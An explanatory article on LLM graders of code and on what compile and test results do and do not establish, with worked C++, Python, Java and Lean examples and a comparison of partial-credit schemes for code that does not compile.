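# Compile and test results as a check on LLM graders of code

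## LLM graders and the checks that run the code

An LLM grader is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that reads code and gives it a mark. Teachers use LLM graders on students' work, and AI developers use them on code that other models write. The older way to mark code by machine is to compile it, run it on inputs whose correct outputs are already known, and compare the results. The outcome does not depend on how anyone reads the code, so it is a natural check on LLM graders, which sometimes give high marks to code that does not work.

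### What a grader receives and returns

A grader takes at least a problem, a submission, and a rubric, and returns a score. The rubric lists the criteria and the points for each. The grader is usually written as f(x, r), where x is the submission, r is the rubric combined with the problem statement, and the value is a number between 0 and 100.

*The Compliance Paradox* (2026), a study of attacks on LLM graders, includes a rubric that divides 100 points among format (10), time efficiency (15), memory efficiency (15), correct handling of ordinary inputs (30) and correct handling of edge cases (30). The model assigns all five scores in one pass, and their sum is f(x, r). It awards the 60 points for correct handling by reading the code, although they concern what the program does when it runs.

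The setup for an LLM grader can be simple. In *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build business web applications, the grader's standing instruction is three short sentences telling it to act as an expert evaluator, score the evidence against the rubric, and reply only with a small structured record containing a score and a brief explanation. Software then reads the score and caps it at the maximum. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to re-mark a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. For each question, their much longer prompt supplied the rubric, a reference solution, marking guidelines and the student's own notebook, up to about 22,000 characters, and the model returned a score with a written rationale.

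The definition in *From Code to Courtroom*, a survey of the field by He, Shi and colleagues (2025), also covers graders that compare two submissions or rank a whole list, and it makes the reference solution optional. f(x, r) is the simple case, in which the grader gives one submission one number.

It is safer to read f(x, r) as the score from one particular run, because a function always gives the same output for the same input and an LLM grader may not. Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, marked the same 23 homework notebooks five times with each of four OpenAI models. With GPT-4.1, 65.2% of the students got the same total on all five runs. With GPT-5 only 13.0% did, and at least one student's total moved by 5 points. They link the difference to temperature, which controls how random a model's output is and which they could not set to zero for GPT-5.

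Most LLM graders never run the code they grade. Among the traits that set LLM judges apart from older methods, He and colleagues put this first, though they also describe judges with tools for running code. The grader in *Trace2Eval* (2026) scores 11 dimensions of quality, seven of them from source code. The other four, such as whether the code executes and how the interface behaves, require evidence from a running program. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, reproduces a grading prompt with four criteria, including "Executability", or whether the code is syntactically correct and will run. The model can only estimate this from the text, even though a compiler would settle whether the syntax is correct.

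### Where graders are in use, and why people want them

Hajizada and colleagues ran their grader on four assessments in a machine learning course of 24 students in spring 2026, and staff reviewed every score before release. *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026) reports a pilot in a 191-student engineering course. The system combined unit tests, which are small automatic tests of separate pieces of a program, with marks and commentary from a language model. The model's marks showed no linear correlation with human marks on the 79 submissions compared.

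Benchmarks for coding agents also use LLM graders, often alongside tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that combines several kinds of check. A build command has to finish without an error, a set of tests has to pass, and a language model reviews the style and design of the change against a written criterion.

The remaining large use of LLM graders is in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and a number called the reward determines which attempts the training will make more likely. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built a model that supplies the reward for software tasks without running any code. Given the full record of an agent's attempt, it outputs YES or NO for whether the attempt solved the task. The reward is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of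 YES and NO. Adding this reward to training raised the share of tasks solved by three percentage points over training on test results alone. However, the grader itself was trained on examples labeled by running tests on the code.

Research on LLM judges in software engineering has grown quickly. He et al. found one study from 2023, 15 from 2024, and, by August, 26 from 2025.

LLM graders are useful even when the code can be run, mostly because tests give no credit for a near miss. Under the usual rule, a program fails unless it passes every test, and Shum and colleagues point out that this signal cannot distinguish between two failed attempts. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that two patches (sets of changes to existing code) can both fail while satisfying different parts of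 what the task required. Their grader checks each patch against weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the score is the weighted share that the patch meets.

Rewarding the share of tests passed gives a program partial credit, whereas the all-or-nothing rule requires it to pass every test. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) studies both rewards. But the share of tests passed measures how many inputs a program handles, not how much of the solution the programmer got right. One missing semicolon can stop a program from compiling, which brings its score to zero even if the rest is correct.

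Tests also give almost no information about design. One FrontierCode task, in a C++ project, was to send every warning message through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function. But if a later programmer changes where the function sends its text, only the first line of the warning will go to the new destination, and no test of the current output would catch that.

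In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 70 refactoring tasks, which call for reorganising code without changing its behaviour. On tests alone, every model they compared would have passed 60 to 80% of the time, but pass rates on the rubric were roughly 15 to 40 points lower. Human reviewers also reject code that passes its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would not have accepted about half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected the original human-written patches. Some rejections were for style, but others were for functional failures that the tests had missed.

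Someone also has to write a test suite and set up a working environment for each project, and *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes test execution as an important bottleneck in training agents. For LLM grading, Gerek and colleagues paid a median of 25 cents to generate a rubric for a task and half a cent for each patch they scored against it. For some work, nobody can write a test. In one exercise from Hajizada and colleagues, students drop an input they choose from a model, retrain it and interpret the change, so the right interpretation depends on which input they dropped.

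Running code is still a better guide to whether it works than reading it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training signals, calls execution the most faithful reward for code generation wherever tests or a compiler can supply it, and treats other signals as supplementary.

### From source text to behaviour

"Running the code" covers several stages, and a program can fail at any of them. For example, suppose students must return the largest number in a non-empty list of integers, and one submits this C++ code.

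```cpp
#include <vector>

int largest(const std::vector<int>& a) {
    int best = 0;
    for (std::size_t i = 0; i < a.size(); i++)
        if (a.at(i) > best) best = a.at(i);
    return best;
}
```

The compiler first parses the code, grouping its characters into statements according to the grammar of the language. It then checks types, making sure that every name has a declaration and every value fits where the programmer put it. The build then translates the function into machine code and joins it to the rest of the program, which here is a test harness. The program runs only after these steps, when the harness calls `largest` on chosen lists and compares each answer with the expected one.

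The student's function passes all of these steps. Given 3, 9, 4, it starts with `best` at 0, raises it to 3 and then to 9, and correctly returns 9. Given −5, −2, −8, it finds no number above 0, so it returns 0 instead of −2. The failure appears only at the last stage, and only when every number in the list is negative. A single edit can make the same function fail at an earlier stage.

| Stage | What has to hold | An edit that breaks it | What happens |
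|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | The text follows the grammar | Delete the semicolon after `int best = 0` | Syntax error |
| Type-check | Names exist and types fit | Write `int best = "0";` | Error: text where a number belongs |
| Build | The pieces join into one program | Rename the function `biggest` | The harness cannot find `largest` |
| Run | The program finishes on this input | Change `i < a.size()` to `i <= a.size()` | It reads past the end of the list and aborts |
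| Compare | The output equals the expected one | None needed | Returns 0 for −5, −2, −8 |

An execution check is any automated test at any of these stages. A compile check is the narrowest kind and tests only whether the compiler or parser accepts the code. What it catches depends on the language. In C++ it covers the first two rows, but Python's own compile step catches the missing bracket or colon and misses most type errors, which appear only when the faulty line runs. Versions matter too, so *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) runs every program in one fixed software environment, with Python 3.11 and a specified C++ compiler set to the 2020 edition of the language.

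Suppose a second student spots the trap with negative numbers and starts from `int best = a.at(0)`, but forgets the semicolon. The harness tests four lists: (3, 9, 4), (7), (0, 0) and (−5, −2, −8). The first student passes three of the four tests. The second, whose method is right for every list the problem allows, passes none because the code doesn't compile. Many teachers would rank the second student higher, and so might an LLM grader with a rubric that rewards method. One response is to mark each answer twice. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) put 50 AI-generated homework answers through a compiler and an automatic grader, then had two experienced teaching assistants assess them by hand.

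### When the grade and the run disagree

To compare a grader with a machine it helps to turn its score into a verdict, by taking everything at or above some pass mark as "correct". The grader can then go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance is a verdict of "correct" on code that is wrong, and a false rejection is a verdict of "wrong" on code that is correct. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses the same pair of terms for verdicts that models reach without running tests, and several of the studies that *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reviews found models erring on the strict side. With invented figures for 100 submissions:

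| | Code is correct (60) | Code is wrong (40) |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: "correct"** | 54 | 10 false acceptances |
| **Grader: "wrong"** | 6 false rejections | 30 |

The false acceptance rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and the false rejection rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. The grader is right about 84 submissions in 100, but the share of accepted code that works depends on how many of the submissions were correct. If the same grader judged 200 attempts at a hard problem, of which only 20 were correct, it would accept 18 of the correct ones and 45 of the incorrect ones, so more than two thirds of the code it approved would not work. A training run that rewarded those approvals would mostly reward failures. In a classroom, the false rejections may matter more, since each one gives a failing mark to a student whose code works.

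The columns in that table require knowing whether the code is actually correct, which no one can look up. In practice, test results stand in for the truth, and tests make the same two kinds of error as LLM graders. Lu and colleagues describe how incomplete coverage lets a wrong solution pass and how a test that requires an exact error message rejects a correct one.

When a grader awards 85 to code that fails to compile or fails a test, the grade may be wrong. It may also be fair credit for something that compiling and testing don't measure, as it would be for the student with the missing semicolon, or the test itself may be faulty. *The Compliance Paradox* proposes that code that fails to compile may earn partial credit, but only up to a ceiling, κ, far below 100. Under that proposal, a score well above κ is definitive evidence that the grader is no longer basing its score on the code.

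## What a failed compile establishes

The ceiling on partial credit depends on the code having failed to compile. A failed compile shows that one version of one compiler, with one set of flags and libraries, did not accept this exact text. It does not establish that the code is broken, because the same text might compile on another machine.

The verdict can be written as C(x, e), where x is the submitted text and e is the environment. Its value is either accept or reject. The environment includes the compiler and its version, the flags, the libraries on the machine, and the names under which the harness saves the files. *Judging Details 2020* (2021), a set of programming contest rules, includes e in its definition of a compile error, which means that the program "did not compile on the judging environment".

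### One text, two verdicts

The compile check is deterministic in the sense that C gives the same result whenever x and e stay fixed. This is an advantage over an LLM grader, whose score for the same notebook can change between runs.

The exceptions are mostly cases where someone forgot to hold part of e constant. For example, a build may download the newest version of a library, or a busy server may stop a slow build halfway. Other exceptions are contrived. A C++ program can read the time of its own compilation, so the line `static_assert(__TIME__[7] != '0');` makes the build fail during one second in every ten.

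Naming the compiler is not enough to specify e. GCC is a widely used free compiler for C, C++ and other languages, and each release from 13 to 16 rejects some code that the previous release accepted.

| Text | Default verdict before | Default verdict after | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ that uses `std::uint64_t` without including `<cstdint>` | GCC 12 accepts | GCC 13 rejects | Other headers stopped bringing in `<cstdint>` as a side effect |
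| C that calls `strlen` without including `<string.h>` | GCC 13 accepts, with a warning | GCC 14 rejects | The warning became an error |
| C that contains `typedef int bool;` | GCC 14 accepts | GCC 15 rejects | The default became the 2023 C standard, in which `bool` is a reserved word |
| C++ with a variable named `concept` | GCC 15 accepts | GCC 16 rejects | The default became the 2020 C++ standard, in which `concept` is a reserved word |

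*GCC 13 compilation errors due to missing headers*, a help page from the Ohio Supercomputer Center, suggests fixing the missing `<cstdint>` by adding the header or going back to GCC 12. The porting notes for GCC 14, GCC 15 and GCC 16 describe the other changes, and in each case a flag restores the old result. `-fpermissive` turns the `strlen` error back into a warning, and `-std=c++17` makes `concept` an ordinary name again. So a student's program can compile at home and fail on the course server without either result being wrong.

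The `strlen` case also shows that a compiler can accept code that isn't valid C. The 1999 C standard stopped allowing calls to undeclared functions, but GCC accepted them with a warning until version 14.

Missing headers are a common mistake. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied programs that seven language models wrote for 1,651 contest problems in C++, Java, C and Rust. Under the basic prompt, missing imports accounted for 56.6% of the compile errors in C++. One GPT-4.1-mini program uses `uint32_t` without including `<cstdint>`, an omission that an older GCC may accept. Missing imports made up 532 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 571 C++ compile errors, but only one of GPT-oss-120b's 102. A ranking of models by how often their C++ code compiles could therefore change with the compiler release.

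### The same slip in C++ and Python

The meaning of a failed compile also depends on how much the language checks before the program runs. Suppose a student writes the function from the earlier example in Python and types `y` where `x` should be.

```python
def largest(a):
    best = a[0]
    for x in a:
        if x > best:
            best = y
    return best
```

In C++ or Java, the equivalent line stops the build because the compiler must find a declaration for every name. Python's compile step accepts the function. According to the *Execution model* chapter of the official language reference, Python looks up such names "at runtime, not at compile time" and raises a `NameError` if the lookup fails.

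The earlier harness used four lists. Given (7) or (0, 0), the function never reaches the faulty line and returns the right answer. Given (3, 9, 4) or (−5, −2, −8), it reaches the line and crashes. The Python student's program therefore passes the compile check and two of the four tests. A C++ program with the same one-letter mistake fails the compile check and all four tests, so a marking rule tied to the compile check would treat the two students very differently. Nogueira and colleagues left interpreted languages out of their study because of this mismatch.

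Compiled languages also differ in which mistakes their compilers catch. Of the 52,669 programs in the study that failed to compile, 23,416 were in Rust, 12,304 in C, 9,953 in C++ and 6,996 in Java. Rust's compiler enforces rules about which part of a program may use or change a piece of memory, and breaches of those rules made up 16.7% of the Rust compile errors under the basic prompt. A C compiler doesn't check for these breaches, so the corresponding mistake in C usually compiles and may then crash the program, corrupt its data or have no visible effect.

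A "Python syntax check" can mean more than one thing. In a comment on Python's issue tracker, ncoghlan (2017) lists three stages at which a syntax error can arise: parsing the file, building a tree that represents the program, and converting that tree into runnable code. The standard function `ast.parse` skips the last stage, so it accepts a file with a `return` statement outside any function, which the built-in `compile` function rejects. Python's *Improve the docs of ast.parse regarding differences with compile()* (2021) added a warning about this to the documentation. Two harnesses running the same version of Python can therefore give different results for the same file if one uses `ast.parse` and the other uses `compile`.

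How much of the work an error affects can also depend on how the code is run. Python compiles a whole file before running its first line, so a missing bracket on line 200 keeps any of the file from running. A notebook compiles one cell at a time, so the same error stops only its own cell and any later cells that need its results.

### Faults around the code

A failed compile shows that x and e are incompatible, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. In each of these examples, the text compiles once someone changes its surroundings.

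| Fault | Submission | Fails | Compiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing library | C++ that begins `#include <Eigen/Dense>` | On a machine without Eigen, a linear algebra library | On a machine with Eigen installed |
| Wrong class name | Java that contains `public class Solution` | In a file called `Main.java` | In a file called `Solution.java` |
| Older language version | Python that uses a `match` statement | Under Python 3.9 | Under Python 3.10 or later |

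Whether the student is to blame depends on the instructions. If the assignment specified Python 3.9, using `match` was the student's mistake. If it only asked for Python, the student had no way of knowing that the course had chosen an old version.

Some systems remove such traps. *Judging Details 2021* (2022) notes that its judging software, DOMjudge, detects the main class of a Java program, so contestants don't have to name it `Main`. Other setups still have them. Nogueira and colleagues attribute 593 of 3,611 Java compile errors under the basic prompt to the lack of a public class, which they say a standalone Java file needs. The Java language has no such rule. Some of those files probably contained no class at all, which older versions of Java reject, and others probably failed because of how the testing setup named or launched them.

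Model-written code can also fail to compile because the file contains something other than the program. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) sorts the compile errors of several models into categories. About a third were syntax errors. The other categories included code in the wrong language (most often Python), replies with no code, and leftover Markdown, the formatting marks that chatbots put around code. If a harness copies those marks into the file, the compile will fail even though the program may be fine. Using the wrong language is the model's mistake, but the code may still be good Python.

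A harness can also reject code that compiles on its own, because the names in the code and the tests don't match. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Sabry Farrag tested 406 edits that models had proposed for programs labelled correct, and 21 did not run. Seventeen changed the name or return type of the method that the tests call, and four imported a package that the test machine lacked. During a trial run, one incorrect function name in Farrag's own harness caused it to report that none of the programs from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, could be loaded.

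Compiling a known good solution in the same environment would expose a fault like that one, but not every fault. A reference solution that doesn't use Eigen compiles on a machine without Eigen, and the student's program still fails there. The compiler's message is often more useful, since "No such file or directory" points to the machine or the instructions, whereas a missing semicolon can only be in the submission.

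### What a pass leaves open

If the environment is set up correctly, a failed compile proves only that the submission cannot pass any test as it stands, because there is no program to run.

A failed compile does not show how close the student came to a working program. Nogueira and colleagues tested whether models could fix their own failed programs when given the error messages. For six of ten types of compile error, the models produced a program that passed every test in 12.4% to 15.4% of cases. For undeclared variables, they did so in only 5.3%. The researchers suggest that a missing import needs one local edit, while an undeclared variable requires working out how the rest of the code uses it. These rates depend on the models' skill at repair as well as on the original programs, but they are a reason not to assume that code that fails to compile is usually one small edit from working.

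A successful compile is much weaker evidence than a failed one. In the earlier invented class of 100 submissions, 60 are correct. If 10 of the 40 wrong ones don't compile, the check removes them and leaves 90 submissions, 60 of them correct. Passing the check therefore raises a submission's chance of being correct only from 60% to 67%, whereas failing it lowers that chance to zero.

Programming contests have long separated the ways in which a program can fail. On the contest platform Kattis, as Kattis' *How judging works* explains, the judge compiles each program, or checks its syntax if the language is interpreted, and only then runs the tests. The main verdicts in Kattis' *List of possible judgements* are these:

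| Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|
| Compile error | The compiler produced no program, so no test ran |
| Run-time error | The program crashed on a test |
| Time limit exceeded | The program ran for too long on a test |
| Wrong answer | The program finished a test in time, with incorrect output |
| Accepted | The program gave correct output within the limits on every test |

Kattis also has a "judge error", for bugs and misconfigurations on its own side. Judging stops at the first failure, so a wrong answer on the third test doesn't show whether the program would have crashed on the fourth. A compile error is the only one of these failures that determines the result of every test. Contest rules can still be lenient about it. Under *Judging Details 2020*, a team receives a 20-minute penalty for a wrong answer but none for a compile error.

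Most failures in contest code occur after it compiles. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 83 contest problems, and wrong answers were the most common failure. Compile errors were also common for several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the count includes replies with no usable code. When the models wrote a plan in words and then coded from it, some of the compile and run-time errors typically turned into wrong answers.

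The later verdicts are also less repeatable than the compile check. In some contest problems, the program exchanges messages with a judging program while both run. According to the rules for an ICPC contest (the International Collegiate Programming Contest), the timing can change which verdict an incorrect submission gets. Farrag had a worse problem because software inherited from an earlier study counted process startup time against the time limit, so many correct programs failed their own tests on a busy Windows machine.

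In some languages, a successful compile establishes far more. In Lean, a proof assistant, the user states a theorem and writes a proof, and Lean checks every step. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, as long as the proof doesn't rely on `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing step that Lean accepts with a warning. But Lean is also a programming language, and compiling an ordinary function establishes much less. Lean checks that the types fit and, unless the programmer opts out, that a recursive function always finishes (which a C++ compiler does not check), but it does not check that the function's answers are right.

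```lean
def largest (a : List Int) : Int := a.foldl max 0
```

This function starts from 0 and keeps the larger number at each step, so it has the same fault as the first C++ version: it returns 0 for −5, −2, −8. Lean accepts it. To catch the fault, somebody has to state a theorem about the function, for example that for every non-empty list the result is a member of the list. That theorem is false for this function, because 0 is not among −5, −2 and −8, so Lean will reject any attempted proof. But Lean would accept a proof that no number in the list is larger than the result, because that is true even of the faulty function. Lean's acceptance proves the theorem as stated, and a person still has to judge whether it is the right theorem.

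### Programs that fail on their indentation

A C++ compiler mostly ignores the spaces at the start of a line, but Python uses them to determine which lines belong to a loop or a function. This matters for a set of programs that Farrag examined from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a collection of short Python tasks. An earlier study had paired a reference solution for each task with versions labelled "buggy". Models then had to decide whether each program met its written requirement.

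Of the 528 distinct buggy programs, 277 did not compile. Most of these failures were indentation errors, and the prompts told the reviewers to ignore indentation. Forty of the programs differed from their reference solution only in indentation. With the indentation restored, 28 of the 40 matched a reference solution with no known defect, 10 matched a defective one, and the other 2 had requirements too unclear to tell whether the reference solution was defective.

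The compile check is right about all 277, since Python will not run them. But for those 28, a reviewer that answered "correct" was following its instructions. The benchmark was wrong to count that answer as a mistake, because the failed compile does not prove that the reviewer misread the code.

Accepting all indentation errors would be just as wrong, because a reviewer who ignores indentation has to guess which block each line was meant for. In a correct version of the Python function above, the last line, `return best`, is indented four spaces. If a student adds two more, the line matches no surrounding block and Python rejects the file. If the student adds four, the file compiles, but the line is now inside the loop, so the function returns after checking one number and gives 3 for (3, 9, 4).

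Farrag left all 277 programs out of the main comparison because they could not run, so the tests could not check their labels. Farrag advises other users of the benchmark to inspect such programs separately, especially where the instructions allow indentation errors.

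## How partial credit treats code that does not compile

Markers disagree about how many marks to give code that does not compile, even when the environment is sound and the fault is plainly in the submission. The schemes in use range from no marks to full marks.

Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025), in *Rubric Is All You Need*, tested LLM graders on 80 answers from a university exam in Java. One part of the exam asked for a method that reads cricket players from a file into a list. Its rubric has nine steps worth one mark each: create an empty list, open the file, skip the header, read each line, split it, create a player, add the player to the list, close the file and return the list. One student created the list like this:

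```java
List<Player> players = new List<Player>();
```

In Java, `List` is an interface, which names the operations a list must support but does not supply the code for them. A program cannot create one directly, so the student needed `new ArrayList<Player>()`. The compiler rejects the student's line, so no part of the method can run. The human graders gave the method 8 out of 9, withholding only the mark for the first step and awarding one for adding players to a list that the program cannot create.

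### Nothing for code that cannot run

A grader that only runs tests would give this method zero. So would the rubric that the teaching assistants used in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, where the models wrote their answers in OCaml, a language with strict type checking. The rubric has four levels, and the lowest level for correctness, worth one point, requires a solution that compiles, though it may pass fewer than 25% of the tests. Code that doesn't compile is "Non-gradable" and gets zero. It also gets nothing for algorithm design or readability, because the assistants assessed those only after correctness.

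This scale produces an odd ranking of the functions that find the largest number in a list. The student who started from 0 passes three of the four tests and gets 3 points for correctness. The student who forgot the semicolon gets none. A function that always returns 0 passes the test on (0, 0), which is exactly 25% of the tests, and gets 2 points. A student with one broken line and little time left would therefore score higher by replacing the attempt with a function that returns a constant.

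The study also converts levels into university grades to rate each model overall. Non-gradable work counts as 0, the lowest level as 4.95 and the highest as 8.45. Getting code to compile is therefore worth more (4.95 points) than improving it from the lowest level to the highest (3.5 points).

The same researchers were more generous when the task was to repair a student's broken program. That task partly measured whether a model could find the error, so a model that found it but failed to fix it could get 2 points out of 4, even though its code still didn't compile.

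### Slips that a reader can correct

The Advanced Placement (AP) exam in computer science, which American high-school students can take for university credit, is far more lenient. Blaheta's *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses* (2024) lists 98,136 students and 494 readers that year, and that many readers need common rules about which errors to overlook. The current rules are in College Board's *AP Computer Science A Course and Exam Description* (2025). Students lose no points for a missing semicolon "where structure clearly conveys intent", for missing braces if the indentation makes the intent clear, or for a misspelling such as `ArayList` if the context leaves only one possible correction.

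In a counterexample from the guidelines, a student declares `int G=99, g=0;` and then writes `while (G < 10)` instead of `while (g < 10)`. Both names exist, so a reader can't assume the student meant the lower-case one, and the error counts.

That loop compiles, although its body never runs because `G` is 99. A program with `ArayList` in it does not compile but can still earn full marks. The AP rule depends on whether a reader can tell what the student meant, which often has little to do with whether the code compiles. Readers also ignore `=` in place of `==`. In Java, `if (done = true)` compiles, but it sets `done` to true instead of testing it.

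College Board does not apply the principle evenly. In one sample question, a student who writes `and` instead of `&&` loses the point for the condition, although the meaning is obvious. A student who writes `≤` instead of `<=` loses no points.

The rules used to be stricter about some errors. College Board's *AP Computer Science A 2024 Scoring Guidelines* (2024) list five one-point penalties, up to a total of three points per nine-point question, including one for using local variables without declaring any. The 2025 edition drops these deductions, and a student now loses no points for an undeclared local variable unless the question specifically requires the declaration. Other errors that used to be penalized, such as returning a value from a method that should return none, can still lose the student a point for the algorithm.

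In its *AP Computer Science A 2026 Free-Response Questions* (2026), College Board told students that only answers entered in the exam application would earn credit. It kept the lenient rules for these typed answers, so the leniency is not just an allowance for handwriting.

Pathak and colleagues give a second example that fits the AP approach. A solution to an anagram problem declares an array called `charcount` but then uses `charCount`, which Java treats as a different name. The sample marks are 4 out of 4, and the written feedback uses the name `charCount`, as if the student had spelled it that way throughout.

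### Separate marks for logic and syntax

An LLM grader needs instructions about such slips. In the main system that Pathak and colleagues built, the prompt includes the compiler's error messages and then tells the model to ignore them, treat faulty syntax as correct and infer what the student intended. A separate program runs the compiler and awards marks for syntax. In their illustration it starts from 5 marks and deducts 0.5 for each error, so the total is

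total = L + (5 − 0.5n),

where L is the mark for logic and n is the number of errors.

The exam was out of 35, so a program with perfect logic and one compile error would get 39.5 out of 40. A program that compiles but omits a one-mark step would get 39, ranking below the one that can't run.

The split also requires deciding what counts as syntax. `new List<Player>()` follows Java's grammar, and the compiler rejects it only because `List` is an interface. If the grader treats the line as a logic error, as the human graders did, the method gets 8 for logic and 4.5 for syntax. If the grader follows its instructions loosely and ignores everything the compiler reported, the method gets 9 for logic and 4.5 for syntax.

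The published results do not test the syntax deduction. The human graders had marked only logic, so Pathak and colleagues left the syntax marks out of the comparison. The system's logic marks had a correlation of 0.91 with the human marks and averaged about 3 marks out of 35 higher. The correlation probably overstates the grader's accuracy, because the researchers chose 20 answers from each of four mark bands, and answers that differ widely in quality are easier to put in order. Another version, which considered one rubric step at a time, had the same instruction to ignore syntax, but its marks averaged 11.5 below the human marks.

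Deducting marks per error also makes the grade depend on the compiler, because compilers report different numbers of errors for the same mistake. The anagram solution uses the undeclared name `charCount` three times. Java's compiler reports each use, so the formula deducts 1.5 marks for one capitalization mistake. In the equivalent C program, GCC reports an undeclared name only once per function, so the student would lose 0.5. The OCaml compiler in the functional programming course reports only the first error in a program. Under this formula, an OCaml student with ten errors would lose no more marks than a student with one.

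### Grading broken code before LLM graders

In *Grading Uncompilable Programs*, Takhar and Aggarwal (2019) used older methods to grade code that does not compile. They worked for Aspiring Minds, which tested job applicants for employers. They argue that employers care most about whether a candidate can find the right algorithm, since a programmer can learn the syntax of a new language quickly.

Their system graded a program by the structures in it, such as a comparison inside a loop that depends on a variable the program changes elsewhere. To find these structures, the system needed the tree of statements and the table of names that a compiler builds. A compiler does not finish building them for code that does not compile, so the researchers tried two workarounds.

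The first was to repair the program. A set of rules inserted semicolons, balanced parentheses, declared missing variables and added return statements, one fix at a time, until the code compiled. If that failed, a statistical model trained on good solutions suggested a replacement for the faulty line. The system accepted a new data type or variable name from the suggestion, but no new operators, expressions or control structures, so that the grade would reflect only the candidate's own logic. This repaired 48% of the programs.

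The second was to relax the compiler's rules by skipping statements it couldn't parse and assuming any missing declarations. This worked for 95% of programs and skipped only about 6% of the code. The final system used the repaired version where there was one and the relaxed rules otherwise.

A linear model then converted counts of the structures into a grade from 1 to 5. It was trained on programs graded by two software engineers, who were told to judge the intended logic and not to penalise compile errors. On five Java tasks, the model's grades had an average correlation of 0.71 with the engineers' grades. The correlation between the two engineers' grades was 0.72.

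The researchers also trained models on programs that compiled, and these models reached 0.85. When the researchers removed the number of tests passed from the inputs, the figure fell to 0.70. Running the code therefore added a good deal of information, even though the grade was based on the quality of the algorithm.

A Chinese technology company used the system to recruit graduates in 2017 and 2018. Of 29,600 candidates, 22% submitted code that didn't compile. Such code had previously received a score of −1. With the system, any candidate who scored 3 or above got an interview, which added 2,457 interviews and 565 hires. The company hired 23% of the interviewed candidates whose code didn't compile and 32% of those whose code did.

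The second group included everyone with a perfect score, so some gap was likely. Interviewers gave candidates two new problems, but they knew whose code had compiled, which may have influenced them. The result is good evidence that employers had been rejecting some capable people over compile errors, though it comes from the company selling the test and doesn't cover how the new employees performed.

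Building the system for three languages took about 15 months, and Takhar and Aggarwal estimated two more months for each additional language. Pathak and colleagues had an LLM grade broken Java using a page of instructions and no training on graded examples. Language models have also made repair easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, the three best models perfectly repaired 78 to 82% of students' syntax errors and 72 to 80% of their type errors. Takhar and Aggarwal faced a harder task, since each program in this study was a single function with one error, but much better models are now available.

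### One method under every scheme

The table applies each scheme to the cricket method, assuming `new List` is the only thing that stops it from compiling. The third row is an invented scheme that reserves the lowest of four levels for code that doesn't compile. The AP mark uses the closest criterion from 2024, a point for declaring and constructing an `ArrayList`. College Board's *AP Computer Science A Past Exam Questions* warns that older scoring information doesn't fully match the current exam.

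| Scheme | Mark for the cricket method | Highest mark for any code that doesn't compile |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0 | 0 |
| OCaml course rubric | 0 of 4, below the lowest level | 0 |
| Lowest level reserved for such code | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Human graders, step by step | 8 of 9 (89%) | 9 of 9, if the error affects no step |
| Separate marks for logic and syntax | 12.5 of 14 (89%), or 13.5 (96%) if the grader ignores the fault | 13.5 of 14 (96%) |
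| AP guidelines | 8 of 9 (89%) | Full marks |
| Grade predicted from features | About 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 among the Chinese company's candidates |

The last row is the least certain. The method fits level 4's description, "correct with inadvertent errors", well, but the model's predictions were off by half a level on average.

These marks are too far apart for any single ceiling κ to suit all the schemes. The lenient schemes are meant to measure what the student understands, whereas the strict ones measure whether the student produced a working program. Either can be reasonable. An exam may be the only chance to find out whether a student knows how to read a file, and a student who gets one class name wrong may still understand the other eight steps. But the OCaml rubric was for answers written by models, and someone who asks a model for a program wants to run it.

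The tools available to the student matter too. The OCaml course has an online environment where students can write, compile and test their code. A student who submits code that doesn't compile there has probably ignored an error message or failed to act on it, and dealing with error messages is part of programming.

Marks for understanding are also easier to get wrong, because the grader has to imagine what the program would do if it ran. The cricket method takes a file name as an argument but ignores it and always opens `InputCricketData.csv`. It still received the mark for opening "the specified file". Even with the `new List` error corrected, it would fail any test that used a file with a different name.

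Takhar and Aggarwal print the code of two hired candidates as examples of correct logic that doesn't compile. One program checks whether the brackets in a text are balanced. It stores each opening bracket and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives, but it ignores a closing bracket that doesn't match. Given `(])`, it ignores the `]` and wrongly reports that the text is balanced. Fixing all the compile errors would not remove this fault.

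### Distance to a version that compiles

One alternative to the bare compile verdict is to measure how far the submission is from compiling. In the earlier notation, where C(x, e) is the compiler's verdict on text x in environment e, the distance would be

d(x, e) = the smallest number of edits that turn x into some text x′ with C(x′, e) = accept.

Counting each inserted, deleted or replaced character as one edit, the student with the missing semicolon has a distance of 1.

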